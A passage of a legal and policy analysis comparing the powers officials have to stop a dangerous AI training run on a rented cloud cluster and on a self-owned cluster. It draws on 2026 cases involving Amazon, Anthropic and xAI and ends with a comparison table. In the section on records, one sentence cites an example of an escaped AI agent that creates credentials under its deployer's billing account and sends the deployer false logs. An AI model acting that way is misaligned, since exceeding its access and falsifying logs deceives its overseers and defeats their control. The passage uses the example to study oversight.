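Providers do cut customers off. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon closed the social network Parler's account with about a day's notice, and no official had to prove anything in court first. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service while the case was pending. The site was down for about five weeks, until it returned on another host.

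But if the provider refuses, officials need legal authority. No US statute requires a cloud provider to stop a training run because an official considers it dangerous. The law also limits how officials can pressure a provider. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing a group for its views. An official who threatened a provider over a model's political answers would probably violate that rule, while a request about hacking would carry much less legal risk.

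Providers may also have commercial reasons to refuse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic. Closing Anthropic's account would therefore damage Amazon's own investment. A big developer may also use several providers. Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google by 2024, so a cutoff by one would leave the other's machines running.

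In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a court could make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed, even though the company had done nothing wrong. A court could similarly order a reluctant cloud provider to help carry out a warrant. Officials would still need grounds for the warrant, and a worrying test result doesn't provide them.

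### Records and secrecy

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using cloud providers this way. It compares providers to banks, which check customers' identities and block illicit payments, and to airlines, which verify passengers and refuse to board some. It proposes that providers secure AI models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules.

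Record keeping was judged "highly feasible" because providers already collect much of the data for billing. A provider could probably distinguish a large training run from the serving of a finished model, and could estimate how much computing the run had used. It would need to see the customer's code or data to confirm what the model was learning from or whether a particular safety test had taken place. It could easily close an account, but blocking one particular model would require the same access. These assessments date from 2024, and the techniques may have improved since.

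Such records would help officials most when the customer is honest about who it is but not about what it is doing. They would help less if the AI system itself were the problem. In Colgan and colleagues' example, an escaped agent creates new credentials under its deployer's verified billing relationship and sends the deployer false logs, so officials checking the customer's identity would find only a real company that pays its bills.

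Officials can already obtain some of this information under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. When the government asks a cloud provider to preserve a customer's records, the provider must keep them for 90 days, and another 90 if the government renews its request. With a warrant, officials can get the customer's stored files, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer. The FBI might therefore have a copy of the weights before the developer knew of any investigation, though the copy would be useless if the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the keys.

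Renting has a real advantage for the state. The Act covers companies that offer storage or computing to the public, so it doesn't reach a cluster that a developer uses only for itself. Officials can search an owned cluster with an ordinary warrant, but the owner will usually know as soon as the agents arrive. Until then, officials have to trust the owner not to delete anything.

Heim and colleagues saw that companies with their own data centers could escape rules written for cloud providers. They wanted the rules to cover these companies too, so that none could avoid oversight by describing its computing as internal. A legislature could write the law that way, and President Biden's reporting duty did cover the owners of large clusters. But the owner would then be checking itself, like a bank looking for money laundering in its own transfers. The law would need outside inspectors to replace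 the independent check that a cloud provider offers.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon's part in the June 2026 export directive is the best-known case of a cloud provider reporting a danger. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 while testing it, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

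Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the warning sound more deliberate. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday evening to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks".

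The warning is weaker evidence for the third premise than it looks. Amazon's researchers found the problem by testing a model that was already public, not by monitoring the machines Anthropic rented. They could have done the same if Anthropic had trained and served Fable 5 in its own data center. Amazon's size and political connections may have helped it get officials' attention, but a large customer or investor with no data centers could have the same advantages. The warning also may not have been decisive, since the National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

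An unreleased model would be a harder test, because outsiders can't try it. The provider might notice that a customer was using 250,000 chips for a single job, but it wouldn't know that the model had done something alarming in the developer's tests. The Stored Communications Act also generally bars a provider from volunteering a customer's records to the government. There are exceptions, including one for emergencies that the provider believes in good faith involve a danger of death or serious injury. An unusually large training run would not meet that standard by itself.

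Officials didn't use Amazon to stop the models either. Early on Friday, June 12, they spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter followed late that afternoon, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had resisted a request but obeyed a legal order within five hours, and a company that owned its hardware would have had the same reasons to comply with that letter. Asking Amazon to close Anthropic's account would have been much less precise, because it could have cut off models that nobody had complained about.

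A developer can also act as an intermediary. Some weeks before the directive, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Officials could make such a request of a developer that owned its machines, but it wouldn't help them when the developer was the company they wanted to stop.

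### When the owner refuses

The fourth premise combines several things that don't all come from ownership. A tenant can go to court as easily as an owner, and a cloud provider may have even more lawyers. On-site generation isn't unique to owners either. A cloud provider can build turbines beside a rented cluster, which would let the dangerous run survive a grid cutoff just as well.

Owning the hardware does let a company keep physical control of it after a judge has ruled. If a tenant defied an injunction, officials could show the order to the cloud provider, which would probably disconnect the chips within hours. The provider would gain little from the training run and could face contempt for helping to continue it. If an owner defied the same order, the judge would have to enforce it through contempt, which might take days or weeks longer. That delay could matter greatly if the run was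 nearly finished, though a company that openly defied a federal court would run an enormous risk.

### The case that ownership changes little

Most of the powers in question can apply whether a company rents or owns its chips. An injunction binds a company and its staff, a search warrant covers a place, the Clean Air Act regulates a polluting plant, and an export letter restricts a named model. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which can exist whether or not the developer owns the property.

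The state may find an owner easier to deal with in some respects. When several companies share control of a system, as in the example from Colgan and colleagues, officials have to work out what each one can do. At an owned cluster, the company that trains the model also has the passwords, the logs and the keys to the building.

The owner of a large site also can't move it, whereas a tenant can take its work elsewhere. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, a day after a senator's staff asked about it, though Amazon said the inquiry was not the reason. WikiLeaks was back on a Swedish company's servers within hours.

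A training run is harder to move than a website because the developer has to find enough chips in one place. Heim and colleagues noted that large training runs needed chips at the same site. If the developer in the worked case could find only 50,000 similar chips elsewhere, a fifth of the 250,000 its run uses now, the last 60 days of the run would take 300 days. Copying the data is easier. For a model with a trillion parameters, a saved copy with everything needed to resume training might take up 14 terabytes, which would cross a 10-gigabit connection in about three hours.

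The owner could rent those 50,000 chips too, so it is not entirely tied to its own site. But a developer that has always rented is more likely to have contracts with several providers already, perhaps in several countries. Heim and colleagues warned that strict rules in one country could drive AI work to countries with weaker ones. An export letter could forbid the developer to send its weights abroad, but it would come too late for copies already there.

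### How much permits help

An owner needs permission from many public bodies to build a large site. Coleman, who studies energy law, argues that this makes projects much easier to stop than to complete, because any one of dozens of courts and officials can block them. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. In Batt's Minnesota case, a judge stopped a data center intended for Google about two months before construction was due to begin.

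This argument is strong for a second cluster but weak for one that is already running. Batt points out that winning an environmental case may achieve little if the data center is finished by then. Owners with permits can also challenge a halt in court. Coleman cites the Trump administration's stop-work orders against approved offshore wind farms as a sign that approvals have become unreliable. One of those orders halted Revolution Wind, a project near Rhode Island, in August 2025, when it was about 80 percent complete. But a federal judge let work resume a month later, even though the wind farm was on a federal lease and the government therefore had more control over it than it has over a data center on private land.

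Permits also don't distinguish owners from tenants very well, because rented sites need them too. At a rented site, however, the cloud provider holds the permits, so officials who threatened them would be punishing a company that might be willing to help.

Officials could make more use of this dependence by setting conditions before a site opens. A state could require a company seeking a very large grid connection to disclose what kind of computing it plans to do. It could also make a tax break conditional on a promise to pause training when a named official asks. Thirty-eight states offer data centers some form of tax incentive, which gives many of them something to bargain with. The federal government could write a similar clause into a lease. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, where a developer could own its chips while leasing the land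 from the government. None of this would help with a cluster that opened without such a promise.

### When the government needs the company

The state may be able to stop an owner but unwilling to do so. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reports that the Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines and that the Defense Department called the data center the turbines power critical to national security. This looks at first like protection xAI gained by building its own site.

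But the Pentagon's stated reason was its use of Grok, and it would have needed Grok just as much if xAI had rented the machines. The Pentagon may also depend on that site less directly than the government implied. A Pentagon official said in a statement quoted by Truthout that the military uses a derivative called the Grok Gov Model in a system for targeting and intelligence. The military keeps its secret networks separate from the public internet, so the copies on those networks probably run on other machines. The Washington Times (2026) describes the xAI facility as a site for training and developing models. Losing power there might therefore delay the next version of Grok more than it would disrupt the current one, though the Pentagon could reasonably say that it needs the updates.

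Ownership can still strengthen the argument. If a company does most of its work at one large site, a threat to that site's power plant endangers all of that work, whereas a tenant might be able to move its military work to another of the provider's data centers. But some cloud providers host many government agencies, and officials might be even more reluctant to close a building that served several of them.

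Anthropic's experience suggests that being useful to the military offers limited protection against government action. Its models were already on classified networks when the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department still sent its export letter in June. SAN's *Feds defend xAI data center's noisy turbines, citing national security* reports that more than 100,000 people on top-secret networks were still using Claude after President Trump told agencies to stop. The government's reliance on Claude evidently slowed its removal.

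xAI owned its cluster and Anthropic rented, but the companies also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that ownership kept xAI safe or that renting left Anthropic exposed. Anthropic had quarreled with the administration over military uses of its models, and the president's adviser David Sacks had accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The disputes also began differently, with private plaintiffs seeking to shut down xAI's turbines and the government itself seeking to restrict Anthropic.

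Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward defended the government's intervention in the NAACP's suit against xAI, saying that "ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law belongs to the Executive Branch". If the courts had accepted that view, the government could have ended the suit but remained free to sue xAI whenever it changed its mind. Another owner would therefore have similar protection only while officials wanted its product, and they may find a replacement quickly. Within hours of the decision to drop Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

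Dependence therefore weakens discretionary federal powers, including export letters, EPA orders and IEEPA. It does less to stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Judge Brown, for example, let the NAACP's suit against xAI continue.

States can become dependent too, and here physical investment matters more. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, Mississippi, and the state's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. A company that rented chips in the state would have less influence over the governor. The cloud provider that built the site would have that influence instead, and might use it to keep a good customer's work running.

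### The same cluster, rented and owned

The table compares the two versions of the worked case. Its times assume that officials have overcome the obstacle in the last column. A cell that doesn't distinguish between the versions applies to both.

| Power | Who receives the order if rented | Who receives it if owned | What stops | How soon | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cutoff | Cloud provider, as a request | Nobody | Everything in the account | Rented: a day or two. Owned: never | Rented: the provider may refuse. Owned: there is no provider |
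| Injunction | Developer and provider | Developer | The named run, on any machine | One to three days, or longer if an owner defies it | A legal claim and proof of probable harm |
| Clean Air Act | Provider | Developer | The turbines, which leaves 200 MW | The same day in a pollution emergency, otherwise months | Valid permits |
| Grid cutoff | Utility | Utility | 200 MW of the 500 MW supply | Moments | No clear legal ground |
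| Export letter | Developer, perhaps also provider | Developer | Foreign access and transfers abroad | The same day | It doesn't cover training by Americans at home |
| DPA rated order | Provider | Developer | The run, if the order takes enough of its chips | Hours to weeks | Rented: the provider may use other chips. Owned: the exception for a company's own use |
| IEEPA | Developer or provider | Developer | Use of the chips for the run | The same day | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
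| Communications Act, wire | Carriers and provider | Carriers and developer | Outside connections, but probably not the run | The same day | At least a threat of war |
| Search warrant | Provider | Developer | The run, perhaps for a week | Within days | Probable cause of a crime |
| Selective Service Act takeover | Provider | Developer | The developer's work, while the government runs the site | After 60 days or more for a large order | A refused order for military articles |
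| Governor's commandeering power | Provider | Developer | The whole site | The same day, until a judge intervenes | A declared disaster |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer | Developer | A model in service | As soon as the order requires | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | Development, deployment or internal use of the model | The same day | Not yet law |

The two versions differ most in the first row. A willing provider could stop the run within a day or two based on a worrying test result alone, while most of the other powers fail when there is only a test result to act on.

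The provider makes an injunction or a search warrant easier to carry out. Its engineers know how to shut the site down in an orderly way, and they are less likely to be suspects than the developer's staff. They could also pause the job and save a copy of the weights before the developer could interfere.

A Clean Air Act order would leave the site short of power in both versions, but the company that decides how to use the remaining 200 MW might differ. An owner could give all of it to the dangerous run. In the rented version, the contract might let the provider decide how to divide the power, and a cooperative provider could give that run none.

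The Defense Production Act is legally stronger against the provider, which lacks the owner's own-use defense. But a large provider might be able to fill the military's order from other data centers. The dangerous run would then continue unless officials could explain why the military needed the chips at that particular site.

IEEPA gives officials more possible grounds to intervene when a developer rents its cluster, because a foreign interest in either the developer's or the provider's property might be enough. If a foreign bank had lent the provider money against the chips, the president could have grounds to forbid their use for the developer's run, even if the developer's shareholders and lenders were all American. Those grounds would not exist if an all-American developer owned the chips and had paid for them in full.

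The Selective Service Act may work better against a developer that owns its hardware, because the government can take over a facility only after a company refuses an order. A cloud provider with spare chips has good reason to accept a military order, while a developer determined to finish its run is more likely to refuse.
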